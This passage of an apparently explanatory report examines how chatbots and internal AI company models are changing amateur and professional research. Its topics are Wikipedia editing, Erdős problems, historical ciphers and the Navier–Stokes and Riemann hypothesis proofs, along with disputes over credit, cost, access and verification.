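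Volunteers wrote this rule, which gives them far more say than the volunteers on Zooniverse or iNaturalist, who could comment on AI policies but did not decide them. However, very few took part. The vote was 40 to 2 according to Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles*, and 44 to 2 in other reports. Reeves and colleagues found that the share of active editors who take part in policy discussions had fallen from a peak of 7% to 0.8% by June 2025. The rule also applies only to Wikipedia's own pages, so editors have no vote on whether Google puts an AI summary of an article above the link to it.

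### Whether asking a question makes knowledge

Kim and colleagues count asking questions as consuming knowledge and answering them as producing it. By that definition, a beginner who switches from asking on Stack Overflow to asking a chatbot produces no less knowledge than before, since asking never counted as producing it. But Kim and colleagues also point out that questions identify unsolved problems and give experts something to answer.

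Only some questions add new knowledge. Someone who asks how to sort a list wants help with something thousands of people know, but someone who asks why a program crashes only with the latest version of a browser is reporting an observation, and may be the first to do so. By one measure, questions about new things are rare. In the year after ChatGPT's release, only 1.9% of questions from people who mostly asked, and 3.3% from people who mostly answered, carried a topic label that had not existed before. This measure misses new problems with old tools, but it suggests that losing 99% of the questions means losing much less than 99% of the new knowledge.

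People who asked questions on Stack Overflow also influenced what others worked on, which volunteers in citizen science seldom do. A student could post a question, and a professional programmer might spend an evening on it. Chatbot users still choose their questions, but they no longer direct other people's attention.

### Better answers and the public record

Perhaps none of this is a loss. A programmer who gets a working answer in ten seconds, fitted to their program and without being scolded for asking, is better off than one who waits a day for a reply on a forum. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan accept that readers can gain even when Wikipedia loses visits, because they measured traffic, not the value of people's time.

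This argument is strong for chatbots and programming, since so many people left Stack Overflow by choice. It is weaker for search summaries, which Google shows to people who did not ask for them. PPC Land describes an experiment with 1,065 Chrome users in which AI Overviews cut clicks to other websites by 39.8% without measurably improving how people rated the experience.

The usual reply is that somebody has to maintain the public record that chatbots learn from. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues worry that models will run short of human text, and that companies with many users will have private data that newcomers can't match. In programming, the shortage may be less serious than they feared, because a model can read a new tool's documentation and source code, then test its own answer by running it. But it can't find out for itself who won a council election or whether a local museum has closed.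 It needs a reporter, and often a volunteer who has combined several reports into an article.

AI could take over some of this maintenance, but people would still have to judge the result. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of Korean Wikipedia, cites research finding that models trying to apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy differed systematically from its editors. If a company used its own model to maintain the record, the company would settle such differences, whereas on Wikipedia anybody can argue about them on the discussion page.

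Individuals can therefore gain while the public record suffers. *Coding Alone?*, a large study of programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, found that the link between a person's output and that person's participation in public reviews and discussions had weakened. When someone corrects a chatbot's mistake, the correction helps at most the company that runs the chatbot, whereas on Stack Overflow it would have been available to everyone, including that company's competitors.

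## Amateurs who solve research problems with chatbots

People occasionally ask chatbots about problems that nobody has solved. On 13 April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old in south-west England with no advanced training in mathematics, gave ChatGPT a problem that specialists had failed to solve for 60 years, and it returned a proof. Three weeks later he was a co-author with Terence Tao, a professor in Los Angeles and arguably the best-known living mathematician.

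### The Erdős problems and their website

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who left thousands of open questions in papers and letters. He often promised money for an answer, from $10 for a minor problem to thousands of dollars for a hard one. Most of the questions concern whole numbers, networks or ways of combining things. Some need only a technique invented after he posed them. Solving one of the harder ones would establish a mathematician's reputation.

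Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which Erdős problems people had solved. In early 2023 he put a couple of hundred of them on a website for his own use, working out the most sensible version where Erdős had been vague. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the list had grown to nearly 1,000 by August 2025, when Bloom added a comment section.

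The comments let strangers work together, at first mostly without AI. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and almost finished a master's degree in mathematics a decade ago, posted some progress on a problem in November 2025. Tao replied that the argument had a flaw, but van Doorn persuaded him that it didn't.

Price had met Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, on a chat server about AI. In December 2025 they began giving ChatGPT batches of problems from Bloom's list. They noticed that it made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they made the problems sound easier. On Christmas morning Barreto announced a solution to problem 333, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had published one in 1977. By 4 January the pair had a solution to problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

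### Problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is *primitive* if no number in it divides another. The set {2, 5, 9, 21} is primitive, but {2, 5, 10} is not, because 2 divides 10. Erdős gave each primitive set a score by adding up 1/(n log n) for every number n in it, where log is the natural logarithm. For {2, 5, 9, 21} this gives

0.721 + 0.124 + 0.051 + 0.016 ≈ 0.91.

Each large number adds very little to a set's score, but a set can contain infinitely many of them. The set of all prime numbers has the highest possible score, about 1.637. Jared Duker Lichtman, now at Stanford University, proved this in his doctoral work in 2022.

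Problem 1196 is to find how high the score can go when the set contains only large numbers. In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues guessed that the limit drops towards 1 as the smallest allowed number, x, increases. The best previous limit was Lichtman's, about 1.399. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), which Price co-wrote, proves that the score exceeds 1 by at most a constant multiple of 1/log x, which approaches zero as x grows.

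The main idea is to use chains of divisors, such as 12, 4, 2, 1. Every number in a chain divides the ones before it, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. If a random procedure produces chains that contain each large number n with a probability of about 1/(n log n), then the score of a primitive set of large numbers is roughly the probability that a chain contains a member of the set. The score therefore cannot be much more than 1.

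The hard part is finding a random procedure with the right probabilities. Earlier work had in effect always divided by the largest prime factor, which leads too often to numbers with only small prime factors and so gives a limit that is too high. The new procedure divides by a randomly chosen prime or power of a prime, and gives larger primes more weight. From 12, it moves to 4 with a probability of 44%, and to 6 or 3 with a probability of 28% each. The weights come from a standard formula in number theory that nobody had thought to use on this problem. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Tao said that the people who had tried the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one".

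### Who did what

Price knew none of this history. He was trying Erdős problems on a Monday afternoon, as he sometimes did. His prompt told the model, GPT-5.4 Pro, not to search the internet, and said that the proof might need new and creative elements. The model worked for 80 minutes, then spent another 30 turning the result into a paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

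Price thought the answer looked right, but he says he doesn't know enough mathematics to check such proofs. He sent it to Barreto, who saw that it was unusual and alerted specialists. Lichtman found the model's raw text "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. But according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), he also thought the argument belonged in "The Book", Erdős's name for the imaginary volume in which God keeps the most elegant proofs.

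| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Posing the question | Erdős and two colleagues |
| Putting it on a public list | Bloom |
| Choosing it and prompting the model | Price |
| Finding the proof | GPT-5.4 Pro |
| Recognising its importance | Barreto, then Lichtman, Tao and others |
| Having a computer check every step | Barreto, with software from the company Math, Inc. |
| Shortening and explaining it | Lichtman and Tao |
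| Using the method on other problems | The paper's eight authors, with more help from AI |

The last two tasks took the longest. Alexeev and his co-authors used the method to settle several other conjectures and to give a shorter proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem. A similar run of GPT-5.4 Pro proved another conjecture from 1966. AI also contributed to the shorter proof, but people supplied the chain and two of the key steps. In a post about the paper on his blog, What's new, Tao separates generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it, which means fitting it into what mathematicians already know. AI made generating and verifying very fast, but digesting still needed experts.

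### Whether Price made the proof or commissioned it

The website and the paper present Price's role differently. Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, the problem's page on the website, credits the solution to "GPT-5.4 Pro (prompted by Price)". The paper lists Price as an author alongside seven other people, in alphabetical order.

Price picked a problem from a list, typed a short prompt and could not tell whether the answer was correct. His part was like that of someone who commissions a portrait, whom nobody would call its painter. An experiment makes his part look smaller still. Tao worried about survivor bias, since people had tried models on Erdős problems thousands of times and reported mostly the successes. Arb Research, a research company, then gave him ten separate attempts at problem 1196 by the same model, which had been told not to search the internet. Eight of the ten produced a claimed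 proof in 38 to 67 minutes, several by a different route. Tao read them only quickly, but if most are correct, almost anyone with the same subscription could have obtained a proof by asking for one.

But nobody else had published a solution, although some people were better placed to do so. In the same discussion, Lichtman mentions that he had periodically asked contacts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind about his own approach, with mixed results. His approach led to a complicated optimisation problem. Price had no approach, so he gave the model the original question, and his ignorance may have helped. He had also spent months learning how to get proofs out of chatbots. He would paste a solution into a new conversation, ask the chatbot to find the mistakes, and repeat until the solution seemed to work. Astronomers still credit Hanny van Arkel with finding the smudge she noticed on Galaxy Zoo,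 although she could not explain it either.

That comparison only partly supports Price's case, because van Arkel noticed something that others had missed, while Price relied on the model for that step. It seems more accurate to say that Price commissioned the proof. But he also chose the question and published the answer, which are parts of research, so he did take part in making the knowledge.

Van Doorn has a stronger claim to his results, although he says that AI deserves most of the credit for several of his recent papers because the ideas were not his. He does some of the digesting that Tao described. He works through each idea until he understands it, then simplifies and generalises it, and he thinks his final proofs are easier to read than ChatGPT's.

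### What the amateurs gained

AI has probably increased the number of people taking part, although nobody seems to have counted them. Quanta Magazine listed the website's four most prolific commenters as Bloom, Tao, van Doorn and Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer.

For a while, amateurs did a surprisingly large share of the work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several start-ups were interested in the Erdős problems, but Bloom found that most of the new results had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models. This changed on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the much better-known unit distance problem.

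A good public model was still essential. In pr337h4m's *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, a Hacker News discussion, one reader reported trying Price's prompt on the free version of ChatGPT and not coming close to a solution. The Pro version cost at least $100 a month. Price and Barreto had also started with a free version, and had Pro subscriptions only because an AI researcher gave them each one.

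These amateurs have more control over which problems they work on than over whether anyone accepts their results. Price can work on any problem he likes, which is more freedom than a Zooniverse volunteer has, although he chooses from a list that Erdős and Bloom made. But he needed help to find mathematicians willing to check his results. He got it from Barreto, who was studying at Cambridge and, by his own account, about to join OpenAI. An equally lucky amateur without such a friend might have waited a long time for someone to read the work.

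The website credits people without credentials when others can follow their arguments. *Erdős Problem #1054* (2026), a write-up of one discussion about adding up a number's smallest divisors, credits one of the main results to a user known only as "jif" and names jif alongside Tao, Bloom and "Liam Price/GPT-5.5 Pro".

### How many problems AI has solved

By August 2026 Bloom's list contained 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. AI accounts for only some of the solved ones. Between January 2024 and August 2025, before chatbots were much use for solving them, 111 problems changed from open to solved.

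AI then sped up progress, at first mainly by searching the literature. Scientific American cites a tally, begun by Tao, of about 100 problems that AI tools had helped to get marked as solved since October 2025, mostly by finding answers already published. When Tao called problem 728 a milestone in January 2026, he similarly said that in most earlier cases where AI seemed to have solved a problem, people later found a solution in the literature.

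A team led by Google DeepMind had the same experience when it tried 700 of the open problems that month. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine. In May another DeepMind team tried 353 problems and solved nine, for a few hundred dollars per problem. At that success rate, about 2.5%, an amateur who tried a few problems at random would probably have solved none.

Nobody seems to have published an exact count of the amateurs' solutions or of the wrong submissions. Bloom's remark is the best evidence for the number of solutions. Problem 333 shows how even careful amateurs can announce a known result as new. Barreto admitted he had made this mistake twice and asked other users to search the literature more thoroughly.

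### The people who have to check

Other amateurs are less careful. Bloom says that many people who use AI on the problems can't verify what it produces, and that some post 100- to 200-page papers that AI has written and checked and no human has read. If a specialist needs 20 minutes per page, a 150-page paper takes 50 hours. If one such paper in a hundred is correct, specialists would spend 5,000 hours on each correct result, and they would have good reason to ignore every long paper from a stranger, including the correct one. Making proofs easier to produce could therefore make it more important to have a degree or know the right people.

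Mathematics journals have the same problem. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026), the Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams says that AI can write something convincing with a mistake that takes a long time to find. Asking another chatbot to check helps a bit, but chatbots miss many errors and report some that don't exist.

Formal proofs are a better solution where they are possible, as they were for problem 1196. But a person still has to check that the statement written for Lean, the proof-checking program, matches the original problem. Colin Snyder, an independent developer, runs a system of up to 20 AI agents and lists proposed solutions to 27 Erdős problems on his website. One of them, problem 123, asks about three whole numbers that may be as small as 1, but Snyder's formal statement requires all three to be greater than 1. The change is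 reasonable, because the claim is obviously false if all three numbers equal 1, but Lean would also accept an unreasonable change, because it checks only the proof. On Hacker News, a reader who had got a 20-minute answer to problem 1196 wished they knew enough mathematics to tell whether it worked. Lean would not have helped that reader much, because they would still have needed to understand the formal statement.

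Most of the people who can judge these results are volunteers with other work to do. Tao has stepped away from the website's community to focus on his own work. If others do the same, amateurs will lose some of the readers who made the site worth posting on.

### Historical ciphers

Amateurs have also used chatbots to read coded letters. In 1809 somebody sent one of Napoleon's generals, Marmont, a message about the positions of French and allied troops, written in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer at a cybersecurity company, gave GPT-6 Astra a blurry scan of the message from a 1969 French army journal. In six hours the model transcribed the symbols and broke the code, which normally takes two kinds of specialist, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026). In The Straits Times'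 *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), Church told the AFP news agency that he had needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period.

He spent several evenings checking the answer and then consulted Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. Tomokiyo is also a hobbyist, whereas the authority in such cases is usually a professional.

Checking a solution to a cipher is usually easier than checking a long proof. If one key turns two dozen lines of symbols into sensible French about real regiments, the key is very unlikely to be wrong. Solutions to short ciphers are less certain, because several keys may produce readable text. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, reported that an Anthropic model had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. The cipher was only two lines long, and the first reader to comment linked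 to an attempted refutation.

### When a hobby runs out of problems

In October 2026 Tomokiyo said that since mid-September people had used AI to crack most of the ciphers on his list. He was excited to see the answers but had "mixed feelings" because AI seemed to have found them so easily. A fellow codebreaker told him, "I feel useless."

AI had let new people into codebreaking, but within about a month its users had solved most of the hobby's best-known problems. Someone who starts next year will have better tools than Tomokiyo had when he started, but far fewer famous unsolved ciphers to try them on. The remaining ciphers are also harder, and Tomokiyo expects some to stay unsolved for years because there is too little related material for AI to work from.

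Lists like his may be especially vulnerable. The historian Breen suggests in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026) that AI does best where experts have already identified the problems, the data is online and people can clearly prove or disprove an answer. Tomokiyo and Bloom both spent years putting problems into roughly that form so that others could enjoy them. Lichtman says AI companies realised that Bloom's list could serve as a benchmark. A company can run a model on hundreds of problems at once. Companies have also automated Price's method of asking, checking and asking again.

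Bloom's list still has hundreds of open problems, and mathematics produces new questions as it answers old ones. The paper on problem 1196 ends with several new questions. But the new questions tend to take more training to understand than the old ones. When Bloom started the website, he hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". That would be good for mathematics, but the obscure problems are the ones a beginner has some chance of solving alone.

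How much this matters to people depends on what they enjoy. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. Van Doorn carries on, and compares himself to someone who plays the piano without wanting a machine to play it better. But he also cared about being first, so in 2024 he took six months off work to finish his own projects while he was still better at mathematics than AI. Similarly, a codebreaker can still enjoy working on a solved cipher without looking at the answer, but can no longer be the first person in two centuries to read the letter.

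New ciphers could still turn up. Church's letter had been sitting in an online archive, and he says many others are too, because historians have more important things to work on. AI is also making more old documents searchable, including 10 million pages of Hebrew manuscripts. Amateurs may do better to look for messages that nobody has listed yet, especially in attics and unscanned local archives.

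## Mathematics done inside AI companies

Liam Price got his proof from a chatbot that anyone could use for about $100 a month. Since May 2026, several of the most famous results in mathematics have come from models that only an AI company's staff could use, so even a professor at a leading university is an outsider to this work.

The first of these results concerned how many pairs of points in an arrangement can be exactly one unit apart. If 100 points lie in a row, each one unit from the next, there are 99 such pairs. A ten-by-ten grid has 180. In 1946 Erdős found arrangements with slightly more pairs than a grid, and he conjectured that no arrangement has many more. He thought that for n points, the number of pairs could grow a little faster than n, but not as fast as n^1.01 or any other fixed power above 1. An internal OpenAI model showed that he was wrong, with what Smithsonian Magazine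 calls a clever solution. OpenAI announced the result on 20 May. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, this was the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

In September, OpenAI solved a much more important one.

### What OpenAI proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

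∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force, such as a propeller. The left side is the acceleration of the fluid and the right side adds up the forces on it, so this is Newton's second law.

For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time. Mathematicians call this a singularity, or blow-up. Viscosity works against it by evening out differences in speed. Real fluids can't move infinitely fast, so the equations of fluid motion would stop describing them at a blow-up.

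In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution. The problem's official description lists four statements, and proving any one of them would settle it. In statements A and B, motion always stays smooth without an outside force, either in endless space (A) or in space that repeats like wallpaper (B). In statements C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, motion can break down in those two settings.

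OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof of statements C and D of the problem. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A swirl forms, shrinks, stretches out "like spaghetti" and spins faster without limit, although the fluid's total energy stays finite.

The hard part is keeping the force smooth. It is easy to write down a fluid motion that blows up, meaning its speed becomes infinite, and use the equation to work out which force f would produce it. Usually that force becomes infinite too, so the blowup is unsurprising. OpenAI's agents found a motion in which the other terms in the equation grow enormous but cancel so precisely that f remains smooth. Their proof did not settle whether a fluid can break down with no outside force.

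Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to earlier work by Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They combined infinitely many "layers", each a well-behaved solution, into one solution that blows up. By 2023 this had worked for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but the force they used was not smooth. Most other experts were using computer simulations. Córdoba likes to joke, "I don't use AI: I have Luis." Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story.

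### How 10,000 agents found the proof

OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. The agents worked in groups and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Different groups received different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, together covering all four statements.

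The staff also gave the agents some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They shared the most useful ideas from each group with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a publicly available model, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

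The Navier–Stokes work took about 130 billion output tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes. That is 13 million tokens per agent, and roughly as much text in total as a million novels.

By this account, OpenAI's staff did little of the mathematics themselves. Like the head of a laboratory, they chose the problems, decided when to drop one and passed ideas between groups. So people still chose the questions, but only a handful of people at one company.

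### The dispute over credit

The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They had spent most of a year on related problems, in what Buckmaster describes as a personal collaboration. They used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and kept their drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In mid-August they got a proof that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force, and a week later they confirmed it in Lean. According to Scientific American, the models' English explanation was barely readable, so Buckmaster and Alpöge began rewriting it step by step. They published the unfinished rewrite late on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

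Buckmaster also published a statement about OpenAI's conduct. A blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* set out both sides.

| | Buckmaster's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the work | OpenAI sent its first prompt after news of the pair's progress had reached it | The work began after a rumour on 1 September, which the company only later connected with the pair |
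| Approach | OpenAI turned to the version with an outside force after learning of the pair's work | Groups of agents tried every version, and the pair's work played no part in the prompts |
| Unpublished drafts | He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions and got no answer | Nobody looked at the pair's data, but anonymised data from their use of its products may, though this is unlikely, have helped improve its models |
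| Credit | An OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, wanted to leave Alpöge out as an author because he works for Anthropic | The company offered to publish at the same time and recognises that the pair were first with their Euler result |

Both sides agree that OpenAI started after hearing that somebody else had made progress, but they disagree about whether it benefited from anything more than the rumour. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, although its Euler proof was quite different. The similarity is weak evidence of copying, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published the underlying strategy and the agents could presumably read their papers. But nobody outside OpenAI can examine what went into the model, so Buckmaster cannot get an independent answer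 to his question about training.

Even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, the rumour was valuable. Willison compares it to computer security, where hearing that a program has an unpatched flaw can now be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. If mathematics works the same way, a mathematician who tells a colleague about progress on a problem may find that a company able to spend millions of dollars within the week solves it first.

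András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, doubts that mathematics was ever as open as some of OpenAI's critics suggest. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he writes that he has always thought twice before discussing unfinished ideas, because other people sometimes run with them. He does not excuse OpenAI's alleged conduct. He is probably right that such behaviour is old, but a human rival who heard a rumour could rarely have produced a proof within days, and few rivals have also supplied the tools that the first team was using.

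On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and the most famous open problem in mathematics.

### What the same run would cost an outsider

Willison worked out that OpenAI's whole effort, which used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems, would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. That is $50 per million tokens. The 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would therefore have cost

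130,000 million-token units × $50 = $6.5 million.

The true cost to OpenAI may have been quite different, because it used an internal model with no public price. Bubeck's own estimate of several million dollars is fairly close.

That price may soon fall for outsiders. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a test has dropped 13-fold a year. If the cost of a run like OpenAI's fell at the same rate, it would decline as shown below.

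| Time after September 2026 | Cost of an equivalent run |
|---|---|
| At the time | $6.5 million |
| One year | $500,000 |
| Two years | $38,000 |
| Three years | $3,000 |

A large research grant could cover the cost after one year, and a keen hobbyist might be able to afford it after three. But the forecast is shaky, because Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, based the estimate on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, and the price of a four-day project with 10,000 agents may not fall at the same rate. If the price fell fivefold each year, the run would still cost $260,000 after two years.

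The bigger problem is that the companies' models improve as well. Suppose a mathematics department can spend $50,000 on a problem and a company can spend $6.5 million, which buys 130 times as much work. If prices fall 13-fold, both can buy 13 times as much, so the company can still buy 130 times as much as the department. The department could afford the Navier–Stokes run about 23 months after the company solved the problem, but by then the company would have moved on to harder ones.

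Money is not always the barrier, either. On 6 October OpenAI released more papers from its internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722, covering 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems OpenAI had given the model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which *On mass-produced math* very roughly prices at $100 to $1,000. It isn't clear whether this includes the failures. The model attempted about 11 problems for each one that produced a result, so if failures are left out and each cost as much as a success, the total would be $1,100 to $11,000 per result.

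Many professors could find that much money, but they could not buy access to the model. OpenAI said in October it was working to release the model responsibly.

### How far behind the public is

People outside AI companies wait for a company to release its model. Those who want a model they can run themselves wait longer, until an open-weight model matches it.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the second wait. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual lag at a little over four months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind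 on cyber*, found a longer lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. None of these figures is specific to research mathematics.

They also leave out the time before a company releases its model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company keeps a model private for three months and an open-weight model takes another three to match it, someone who relies on open weights is six months behind the company.

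A six-month lag in access to models is now a serious disadvantage for anyone who hopes to be the first to solve a famous problem, though it matters very little to a lecturer who wants help explaining a theorem or a biologist who needs a statistical method. OpenAI's unit distance result, the first solution to a fairly famous problem, came exactly six months before Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Someone using models six months behind would have been able to solve the unit distance problem at about the time Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, solved the most famous problem of all.

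### What mathematicians are worried about

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that they see a "severe misalignment" between the aims of AI companies and those of mathematics. Companies race to solve famous problems to show what their models can do. Mathematicians also want people to understand more, and the signatories think the "mass production" of AI proofs endangers the culture that makes this understanding possible.

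Terence Tao signed it, although he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. His doubts had been growing before September. Howlett's *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* reports that in July he told the International Congress of Mathematicians that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". In June the field's international union had endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which also called for action. These people have about as much epistemic authority as anyone in mathematics, but they had no direct say over what the companies did, so they resorted to public appeals.

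Marco Gualtieri, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, worries most about ownership. Gualtieri (2026), in *Mathematics and the LLM*, accuses the leading American AI companies of seeking "the privatization of all scientific inquiry", with research sold by subscription. He wrote this in August, before the Navier–Stokes result. He hopes the technology will let mathematicians question the whole literature and escape their narrow specialisms. But he wants models and their training data to be open, and he doesn't want a few private owners to control computing power.

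OpenAI put its proofs online, where anyone can read and build on them, so "privatization" is not quite the right word for the results so far. It better describes the means of producing the next ones.

In *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, Buckmaster (2026) is hopeful about the field despite his dispute with OpenAI. He compares September 2026 to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue was a supercomputer that the public could not use, but today a phone plays much better chess. Strong programs gave players everywhere access to high-level preparation, and the best players now come from more parts of the world than ever. He thinks something similar could happen in mathematics as computing gets cheaper. He believes mathematics will continue, although he thinks the race to be first to solve a famous problem is over.

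The comparison with chess works better for learning than for discovery. Chess players can start a new game every day, and it doesn't matter that a computer would have won it, but a conjecture can be proved for the first time only once. By the time a phone can solve the problems of 2026, somebody will have published the answers. Buckmaster would reply that understanding the answers matters more than the answers themselves, and that this work remains. He also sees a danger in companies competing with their own customers using models the customers can't get, and cheap computing alone would not remove it.

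Juhász thinks mathematicians are confusing their own interests with the purpose of research, which is to enlarge public knowledge. Some of his colleagues want to reserve certain problems for people, and he objects, like Julian Togelius's critics, that the same reasoning would justify turning down a cure for cancer. It is hard to defend keeping AI away from problems that matter to the public, and if the problems don't matter to the public, it is hard to say why the public should pay for the work. This is a good argument against a ban. It doesn't address the concern of Gualtieri, who would be glad to see AI solve problems but objects to a few companies controlling it.

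Juhász also assumes that a published proof adds to public understanding, at least when people can read it. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) explains why reaching that understanding often takes a lot of further work. Henry Cohn spent years on a problem that Maryna Viazovska eventually solved, which won her a Fields Medal. He was glad, because her solution opened up new work for him and many others. He finds that AI proofs are often cryptic and full of needless calculation, even when they contain important new ideas. Somebody still has to "digest" them, in Tao's term, and mathematicians get less credit for that than for discovery. Programmers call this kind of postponed work "technical debt".

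On this view, the company gets the publicity, and mathematicians on university salaries do much of the remaining work. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results, which would cover some of that work. It has also promised clearer papers. If models become good at explaining their proofs, Cohn's objection will be much weaker, but Gualtieri's will not.

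### Who judges the results

Finding a result and judging it are different kinds of authority, and formal proof can spread the second without spreading the first. Being able to check a proof in Lean does not give anyone access to an unreleased model. But when OpenAI published its Lean files, anyone could run them through a checker, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out. Previously, almost everyone would have had to trust the few specialists able to follow a long proof about fluids.

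Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, at 17 million lines of Lean, is the most extreme example. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take 590 days. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that there is no readable version because Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages. Yet independent mathematicians had confirmed the proof with several checking programs by the next day. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library endorsed it.

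The authority to decide whether an Anthropic employee's proof was correct lay with open software and the fairly small group of people who maintain it, not with Anthropic. Anyone who distrusts them can run a different checker.

As with the Erdős problems, a person still has to check the formal statement. Yates (2026) makes this point about the Riemann hypothesis in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. OpenAI's October release included a partial version of the hypothesis, called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, with a 199-page paper. Leech and his co-authors note that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition from Lean's library. Many more mathematicians, including some with no post at a leading university, can check nine lines than 199 pages.

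Most of the October results lacked this protection. Only 42% of the 372 problems came with a complete Lean proof, so readers had to check more than 200 by hand or take them on trust. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and another 14 had needed repairs. Leech and his co-authors consider this normal for new mathematics, but few human teams publish 722 papers at once. OpenAI released its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders could learn little about how it had obtained the rest.

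Lean cannot determine whether a theorem is important or explain why it is true. In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check without understanding it, from an intelligible one, whose ideas people can grasp and use. People used to need the ideas before they could build a huge logical proof, but AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede therefore say that OpenAI has given an answer about Navier–Stokes but not yet a solution.

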